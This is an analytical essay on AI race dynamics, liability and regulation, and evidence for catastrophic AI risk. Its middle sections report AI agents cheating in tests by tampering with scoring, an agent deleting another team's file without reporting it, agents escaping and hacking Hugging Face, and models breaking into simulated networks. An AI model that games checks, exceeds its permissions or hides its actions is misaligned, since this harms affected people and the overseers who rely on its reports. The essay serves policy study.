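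The problem is easier to solve in the top part of this gap, where each company would prefer to be careful as long as it could trust its rival to be careful too. If the probability of disaster is 70%, for example, playing UNSAFE against a SAFE rival is worth 45, which is less than the 50 from playing SAFE. With s = 1.5, SAFE is the better choice against a SAFE rival from 67% upwards. Below 67%, each company would be tempted to play UNSAFE even against a rival it trusted completely.

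More competitors make the problem worse, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one reckless team, and one is enough to take the prize from everyone else. With N teams, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. For five teams it is 94%, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. For eight teams, the top of Brookings' estimate of how many companies California's law covers, the formula gives 97%.

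The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the winner takes everything. The gap is 2/(3s) wide, so it is widest when cutting corners saves hardly any time. If UNSAFE companies are only 10% faster, the gap runs from 9% to 70%, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. Real AI companies can be months behind and still sell their products, which should considerably weaken the pressure to cut corners. The second assumption is that earnings count per round, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. If earnings counted per race, two SAFE companies would do better than two UNSAFE ones at any probability of disaster above zero, and the gap would run from 0% to 67%.

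The chance of being found out does not appear in either formula, since one round's lost income is trivial compared with the prize. It matters in a long race, where the prize is remote and companies depend on their regular income. With the paper's standard values for income and cost and no detection, two SAFE companies do better than two UNSAFE ones in a long race when the probability of disaster exceeds 50%. If UNSAFE companies have a 50% chance of being found out each round, that threshold falls to 33%. Caution also spreads more easily in a long race, sometimes even when the companies would earn more by taking risks.

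### The missing public

Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the average earnings of the racers, which leaves out customers and bystanders. The probability p is the chance that a reckless company loses its own earnings, so the range from 33% to 78% does not indicate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

The omission matters most when p is low. A 5% chance of disaster falls in what the paper calls the "innovation zone", where regulation would reduce welfare. That conclusion is reasonable if the disaster is a failed product launch, but not if it kills people who had no stake in the race. The paper includes a version in which a disaster also hurts the rival company, but in a short race this leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a SAFE company that has lost to an UNSAFE one has almost no payoff left for a disaster to reduce.

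To include the public in the model, suppose each disaster also does outsiders harm equal to h times the value of the prize. Safe play is then better for racers and the public together when p exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). If s is 1.5 and h is 9, this lower threshold drops from 33% to about 3%. The upper threshold stays at 78% because the racers don't bear the extra harm. Between about 3% and 78%, unsafe play now spreads even though racers and the public together would be better off without it.

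The public can also gain from a fast race, for instance if a medicine arrives sooner. If a disaster would destroy those benefits too, counting them raises the lower threshold back towards 33%, but never above it. The paper's figure is therefore the most favourable to recklessness that this simple extension allows.

In the model, companies race even though they already bear some of the cost of harm, since a disaster takes everything they have earned. Coming second also leaves them with nothing, so they have little reason to fear disaster more than defeat. To deter them, consequences would have to cost more than the lost winnings or arrive before the race is over, which is a demanding standard for fines, liability and insurance to meet.

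### Sanctions, rewards and promises

Companies can slow down a reckless rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds SAFE players who do this but lose some of their own speed. If the sanction is strong enough to stop an UNSAFE rival completely, safe play wins throughout the gap, even when the punisher has to stop too. Weaker sanctions close part of the gap.

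Sanctions cause a problem when the risk is low. With s = 1.5 and a probability of disaster below 33%, the racers earn more by being UNSAFE, but effective sanctions stop them, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem. A SAFE company rewards another SAFE company by helping it go faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. If the help adds 0.5 more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's, the upper threshold falls from 78% to 67%. But companies that accept help without giving any do better than the givers, and between the lower and upper thresholds, sanctions usually reduce unsafe play more than rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore favour sanctions for technologies known to be risky, such as new aircraft and medical products, and rewards where nobody yet knows the risk.

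The effects of a new technology are usually hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way round this. Before the race, each of two companies may offer to promise to play SAFE, and the promise binds only if both agree. If one company then breaks it, either the rival that kept its word or an outside body such as the European Union imposes a sanction. A company that openly refuses to promise faces no sanction.

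In the main version of the model, companies willing to promise play UNSAFE if their rival refuses, so no company can gain an advantage by refusing and then racing against a careful opponent. Each company gets 50 in the table if both promise and 30 if either refuses, so both gain by promising. If the probability of disaster were 20%, two UNSAFE companies would get 60 each, and both would refuse. The companies make the right choice in both cases without a regulator having to estimate the risk. Han and colleagues report that such promises, backed by sanctions, lead to good outcomes in every kind of short race they considered.

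Those outcomes are good for the racing companies, however. Voluntary promises can stop companies from harming each other, but they give them no reason to stop harming anyone else. Suppose again that a disaster would do the public harm worth nine times the prize. If the probability of disaster is 20%, both companies still refuse to promise, nobody punishes them, and the public bears a risk far above the 3% at which caution becomes worthwhile overall.

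The structure of the industry may also matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises a further study in which a few players had many connections and most had few. The conflict between individual and collective interest shrank significantly, and so did the need for regulation. The AI industry may well have this structure, with a handful of companies that many others imitate, in which case a lot would depend on how those few behave.

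### What people did in an experimental race

The players in these models follow simple rules, and real people might be more or less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online between June 2024 and July 2025. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company. A Safe move advanced it by one step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner could lose everything from the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or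 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and expected more caution at 90%. They found no difference. After the first round, people in the 60% group chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% in the 90% group. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played either.

At 90%, choosing Unsafe is reckless for the pair. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if they always chose Safe. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would expect only 5.4, so choosing Unsafe would still be slightly better against that rival.

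People whose maximum risk was only 10% chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The difference was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and barely statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret because the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

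Fernández Domingos and Han found nothing in their planned comparisons, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For someone who had just played Safe and was in a typical position, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But in a separate model that gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so some of what looks like copying may come from differences between pairs.

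The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3 (p = 0.048). This effect was significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly lower the further behind the player was.

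Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these later findings are exploratory and do not establish causes. The experiment does show that many people keep taking risks in a race even when they are the ones likely to lose. It gives moderate support to the idea that recklessness spreads from person to person, and very little to the idea that falling behind triggers it. Because the experiment included no outsiders, it could not test how people behave when the harm falls on them.

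### Do customers reward safety?

Critics of the argument can reply that care helps a company win the race, because businesses want AI agents that do their work properly. An agent that fakes its results or deletes the wrong files is a bad product, and its maker will lose contracts to more careful rivals. Han and colleagues partly allow for this in their original paper, where they admit that public trust could affect how long the race takes and that their model leaves this out.

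Governments require drug companies to test drugs before selling them, even though the companies have good commercial reasons not to poison their customers. Han and colleagues, in the paper on incentives, mention drug development as another race in which a company might skip proper trial procedures to be first with a cure for cancer. As with lead in food, customers usually can't tell which products are harming them.

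Customers can punish a harmful product without a regulator's help if they are the ones it hurts, they can trace the harm to it, and they can switch to something else. X-corp's users can do little of this, while a business whose agent keeps botching its accounts is in a much better position.

New data bear on that easier case. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

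OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI. Several open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter, were also among those that cheated most.

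This gives critics of the argument some support. Under the race model, we would expect the industry's leaders in particular to cut corners, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among those leaders. At least for this kind of misbehaviour, a company can evidently build a competitive product that rarely cheats. Customers may be part of the reason, but the companies' own research, fear of regulation and embarrassment over past incidents could explain it equally well.

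Supporters of the argument can point out that large companies still sell models that cheated in more than half of the test runs. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so Google's own products have very different records. That could mean that Google is learning, or that it takes less care over some products than others. The tracker contains no sales figures, so it can't be used to tell whether companies lose customers when their models cheat. Until December, buyers also had little independent information about safety, because most public data came from the developers themselves. If customers do reward safety, the worst models should lose business now that anyone can look up their results.

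A good score on one set of tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. These were different tests of earlier models, so the drop to 0.8% doesn't measure progress. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA.

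Small acts of cheating matter more if they predict larger ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats a warning that they do. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August, which found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Most of the cheating in Gray Swan's test would hurt the customer, which is where market pressure ought to work best. But in one example Faisal describes, an agent was assigned to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. Whoever assigned the task got the space they wanted and might never have had a reason to complain.

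## Which consequences would change behaviour

A company has a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as the team whose file disappeared, only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the company and makes it pay. The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated obeying the law as a decision like any other, in which people compare what they would gain from an offence with the punishment they expect. Applied to a company, his approach gives a simple condition for deterrence:

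p × F > G.

A penalty deters a company if its size, multiplied by the chance that the company is held to account, exceeds what the company gains by behaving badly instead of well. Suppose a company gains $500 million by skipping several months of safety testing and has a 10% chance of being held to account. A $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of only $100 million, so the company still comes out $400 million ahead on average. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. If investigators could raise the chance to 20%, a penalty above $2.5 billion would be enough.

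Relying on rare but enormous penalties soon fails to deter society-scale harm. The formula seems to favour this approach because raising penalties costs a government very little, while raising the chance of detection requires inspectors and trials.

### Where deterrence fails

*The damage can exceed everything the company owns.* *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets could cause an accident costing $100 billion, and a $500 million safeguard would cut the chance of that accident from 3% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage by $2 billion, but the company's expected liability by only $400 million (2% of $20 billion), so the company does better without it. Companies can deliberately worsen this problem by moving risky work into a subsidiary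 that owns almost nothing.

*It may be impossible to trace the harm to the company that caused it.* Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If a company has a 1% chance of being held to account, deterring it from a $500 million gain takes a penalty above $50 billion. A company with $20 billion cannot pay that, so no penalty would deter it from that gain unless its chance of being held to account were above 2.5%.

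*The harm may have no single cause.* Courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In an event like the flash crash, each trading company could argue that the market would have fallen anyway. Gabriel Weil, a law professor writing for the Institute for Law & AI, says a leading lab may also push its rivals to move faster and take less care. He thinks making that lab pay for the harm its rivals then do would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

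An AI disaster may leave no court to act, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. The company's managers would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but almost all of the loss would fall on other people.

### Paying after the harm

Negligence and strict liability are the two main rules for making companies pay damages. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than it should have, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which the law already applies strict liability.

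Negligence can work better than strict liability when a company cannot pay the full damages. In the example above, the safeguard saves the company an expected $400 million under strict liability, because a 1% chance of losing everything remains. Under negligence, buying the safeguard frees the company from liability, which saves it an expected 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. That is more than the safeguard costs. The company would need assets of more than $25 billion for the safeguard to be worth buying under strict liability, but only about $17 billion under negligence.

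However, negligence requires a court to decide how much care was enough, and frontier AI has no settled standard. It also leaves a careful company free to ignore the risk that remains. Suppose the model would earn $300 million after all costs, including the safeguard, but still carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident. That risk has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the company should not release the model unless it benefits other people a great deal. Under negligence, the company would pay nothing for this remaining risk. Under strict liability, its expected payment would be only $200 million because its assets are limited, so it would still release the model. A company with enough assets to cover the full damage would face the whole $1 billion expected cost and would not release it.

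*Compulsory insurance* can pay for the damage that the company's assets can't cover. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion with the safeguard and $3 billion without it. The company would spend $500 million on the safeguard to save $2 billion in premiums, and the remaining $1 billion premium would stop it from releasing a model that earns only $300 million.

This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which could lose its own assets. Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes the same point and warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil describes his version, in which the required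 cover rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers may still refuse to sell $100 billion of cover for a kind of accident that has never happened.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for near misses. Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He would therefore have courts charge for that risk earlier, when a related but much smaller accident comes before them.

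Suppose a company releases a model that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion. There is also a 10% chance that the model's agents will escape and do $50 million of damage before somebody stops them. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages in the second case, the company faces an expected penalty of $1 billion. It then has to take the catastrophe into account in advance, even though nobody could sue over the catastrophe itself.

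The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of one were 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, and the company could not pay. Weil accepts that liability works badly for dangers that are unlikely to come with any warning. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. A court could counter this by awarding the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger danger, but it would need to know a lot about AI to identify them. American law is also an obstacle, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 200 times as large.

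### Acting before the harm

A regulator can fine an AI company for skipping a required test before anyone is hurt, just as police can fine a speeding driver. The fine can be much smaller than the damage a catastrophe would do, because it only has to exceed what the company gained by skipping the test. Fines can also apply when many parties contribute to a harm, since each company is fined for its own part. When even the largest affordable fine is too small to deter, Shavell discusses criminal penalties, such as prison.

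*Licensing before release* goes further, because the company cannot sell the model until it has satisfied the regulator. Its effect doesn't depend on the company's wealth, on tracing the damage or on anybody surviving to sue. But Shavell points out that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to write suitable rules, which here requires knowing what a safe model looks like. He adds that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for any remaining harm.

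*Audits and whistleblower protection* raise the chance that somebody discovers misconduct. If they raised it from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the misconduct in our example, which gains $500 million, would drop from $5 billion to $1 billion. They don't penalise wrongdoers by themselves, so they need to be combined with fines or liability. Auditors also need real access, as Critch and Russell's story of X-corp illustrates.

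None of these measures covers every failure, and Shavell suggests that a combination would probably work best. Liability and insurance suit harms that a court could trace to a company and that the company could pay for. Only measures that take effect beforehand can work against an existential catastrophe, and these include Weil's near-miss damages.

### The penalties in late 2026

The table compares the maximum penalties in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also shows how likely a penalty would have to be to deter a company with $50 billion in annual revenue from a violation that would gain it $500 million.

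| Law | Maximum penalty | For this company | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 33% |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $3.5 billion | 14% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
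| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |

The comparison is a little unfair to the American laws. SB 53 penalises companies for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents or breaking their own safety plans. Publishing a document costs little, so a $1 million fine may well be enough to make a company do it. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, and victims can still sue for damages under ordinary law. But a $1 million fine would not deter a company that could gain $500 million by abandoning its own safety plan.

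Unlike the others, the European penalties increase with the company's size. But they are maximums, and a regulator that usually imposed a tenth of the maximum for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models could not deter a company from pursuing this gain.

### Who may stop a model

A draft federal bill caused a dispute in October 2026 over how hard it should be to block a dangerous model. Politico published the text, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and similar to those classed as catastrophic under SB 53. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

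*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, and both require outside evaluators. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, let them certify themselves, and let the companies they assessed pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects such auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The auditors would then be in the same kind of race to cut corners that they are supposed to prevent among AI companies.

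The draft required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, it did not require the court to consider the harm of allowing the model. The draft put the burden of proof on the government, although the developer usually has most of the evidence.

It is reasonable to involve a court, because a government that could block any model on its own authority could use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that danger in mind. But a court can restrain the government and still require the developer to produce evidence of safety. Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

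Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted mistakes and said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, as reported in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He also supports compulsory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and powers to delay or block dangerous models.

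Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to halt development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, without waiting for Congress to act. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack, alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped and that the company did not notice for days. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

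The groups rely on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they are challenging five practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. They also quote the companies' own executives on the danger of catastrophe. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny published its report, the day after the filing.

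An injunction (a court order to stop) would avoid all four failures of deterrence because it takes effect before the harm. But winning one will be difficult, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to halt an entire industry based on a general law about business practices. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft was also written to stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the draft had been law, it would probably have ruled out much of what the groups want.

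### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photograph of a real person and have it generate an image of that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

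The EU's Digital Services Act already required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks its service created. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had filed mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

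Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over Grok's sexual deepfakes. It could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission began its own investigation later that month, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

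The outcry, the blocks and the threat of fines led X to change its policy within days of Ofcom's announcement, before any regulator could have finished an investigation. X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The product changed more slowly than the policy. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after X's announcement, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts.

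Formal penalties have been much slower. In October Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation, and Vergnolle described the Commission's case as unresolved on 3 December. That week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or just better enforcement of those it had. The reports that left out Grok suggest enforcement was at least part of the problem.

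Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that X was an early example of changed behaviour (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). A few days earlier, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) had reported that X was dealing with hate and terrorist content more quickly. We can learn little about Grok from that improvement, and Ofcom still had serious concerns.

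A smaller case looks more like textbook deterrence. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the provider introduced the checks. Complying was easy because companies can buy age checks ready-made. At X, bad publicity may have been part of the gain. Vergnolle links to a report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, a penalty wouldn't deter anyone unless regulators also took away that gain.

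The Grok case shows that pressure can quickly change what a company promises, but not that fines prevent harm. No fines had been imposed, and nobody can separate the effect of threatened fines from the effects of the public anger and the blocks.

### Objections

Critics worry that heavy consequences would stifle innovation. Their worry has some basis, because AI companies don't collect all the benefits they create, just as they don't bear all the harm they cause. Suppose a medical model has an expected harm of $1 billion and is worth $3 billion to the public, but its maker can earn only $300 million from it. Strict liability with full insurance would keep the model off the market, although society would be better off with it. The race model's result on over-regulation also supports their argument.

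When lawsuits threaten to drive a useful product off the market, governments can arrange compensation for the people it harms instead of excusing the harm. In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving American companies out of making childhood vaccines, so Congress set up a compensation fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Victims could receive money, and companies kept making vaccines. Such funds weaken deterrence, so they make most sense for products with large and well-proven public benefits.

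The Anthropic draft gives some support to the fear that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Licences and insurance also burden small companies most. Legislators can exempt them, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties, though a small company can also build something dangerous. One advantage of liability is that an industry has no single agency to win over. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should play the leading role, in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's case is persuasive for harms that companies can pay for, but his opponents are closer to the truth about the largest harms, because his own remedy depends so much on near misses.

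Strict rules may also drive companies abroad. But a company that moves its laboratory must still follow European law if it sells to Europeans, and few large companies would give up such a market to avoid a safety test. The threat to leave is more credible when a single small state makes the rules. It is also serious when it comes from developers who need no foreign customers, such as those working for a government. Only agreements between countries could bind these developers.

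Open-weight models are the hardest case. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Somebody may remove the downloaded model's safeguards and use it for a crime without leaving a trace that leads back to the developer. Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties who have assets and some control over the person causing the harm. For an open-weight model, that could mean the company that published it, or a cloud provider that knowingly runs a dangerous version. The publisher has real control only until it releases the model, so testing before release matters more than for any other kind of model. But a fine in California will not deter a publisher with no money or customers there.

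## The case for treating catastrophe as a serious possibility

Deterrence works worst against the largest harms. How much this matters depends on whether harms that large could really happen. The second of the three main arguments concludes that the chance is high enough to act on. It has five premises:

1. *Ability.* AI systems can do very large harm, or soon will be able to.
2. *Use.* Some people will misuse them, or some systems will act against instructions.
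3. *Failed safeguards.* The measures meant to prevent this sometimes fail.
4. *Failed containment.* Society's defences may not contain the result.
5. *Precaution.* With so much at stake, a chance that is not negligible justifies precaution.

Ability, use, failed safeguards and failed containment are successive steps toward catastrophe, as in the blackout scenario. The premise about precaution then makes a possible catastrophe a reason to act. "Serious possibility" here means a much lower probability than the 65% Sherman Kent had in mind at the CIA. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can accept the whole argument.

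### What the systems can do

The clearest evidence of dangerous ability comes from computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

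Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the models only a goal and administrative control of the research systems. Nobody had planted a weakness, so the models had to do their own security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team, one group of Windows defences was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models better initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. However, AISI noted that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

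The security company Irregular, which had tested GPT-6 Astra earlier, was less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy weakens that reassurance because the network was hardened, but only partly, since nobody was defending it.

A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The Astra models' actions at Zero Energy closely resemble the second, although the target was simulated.

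AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US agency NIST, which use different mathematics. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

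A common objection is that AI companies exaggerate their products' powers to attract investors. That motive doesn't apply to AISI, which has no model to sell. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers scepticism about companies' claims healthy, particularly when they are about to sell shares. But in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he also doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do, and he calls the risk to cybersecurity "undeniable" after the year's hacking incidents.

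A better objection is that causing a catastrophe takes much more than breaking into a network. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted hospitals across England and cost the National Health Service £92 million. A hundred such attacks would cost £9.2 billion, which would be a society-scale harm but hardly a catastrophe. The case for catastrophe therefore has to rest on attacks on systems that whole populations depend on, or on abilities outside computing, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

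The evidence on those other abilities is weaker, but judgements about what AI can't do have proved unreliable over time. *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, which the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales finished in February 2025, called the cyber abilities of language models rudimentary and said their biological abilities probably did not yet add much to the risk of weapons spreading. Its view of cyber abilities was out of date within two years. That doesn't prove the same will happen in biology, but it is a good reason not to assume that current limits will last.

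Recursive self-improvement could remove many limits at once. In a small experiment, Conitzer gave a commercial model a single general instruction to train a language model from scratch. It did so, then tried improvements when he asked for them. The new model was poor, as he expected given the modest computing power available. Conitzer thinks this shows that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but not that it can design a significantly more capable successor on its own.

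### Misuse and disobedience

For most of 2026, sceptics could point out that more capable models had not led to more attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. British officials were still describing the same mismatch in early November.

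On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers take software that security teams use to test their own defences and combine it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

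The best objection also comes from the NCSC's own findings. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. But organisations have neglected good practice for years and got away with it because attackers had limited time. An AI agent can search thoroughly for a forgotten password or an unprotected system without taking up much of an attacker's time. The rise is therefore strong evidence that people will misuse AI on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they will use it for anything catastrophic.

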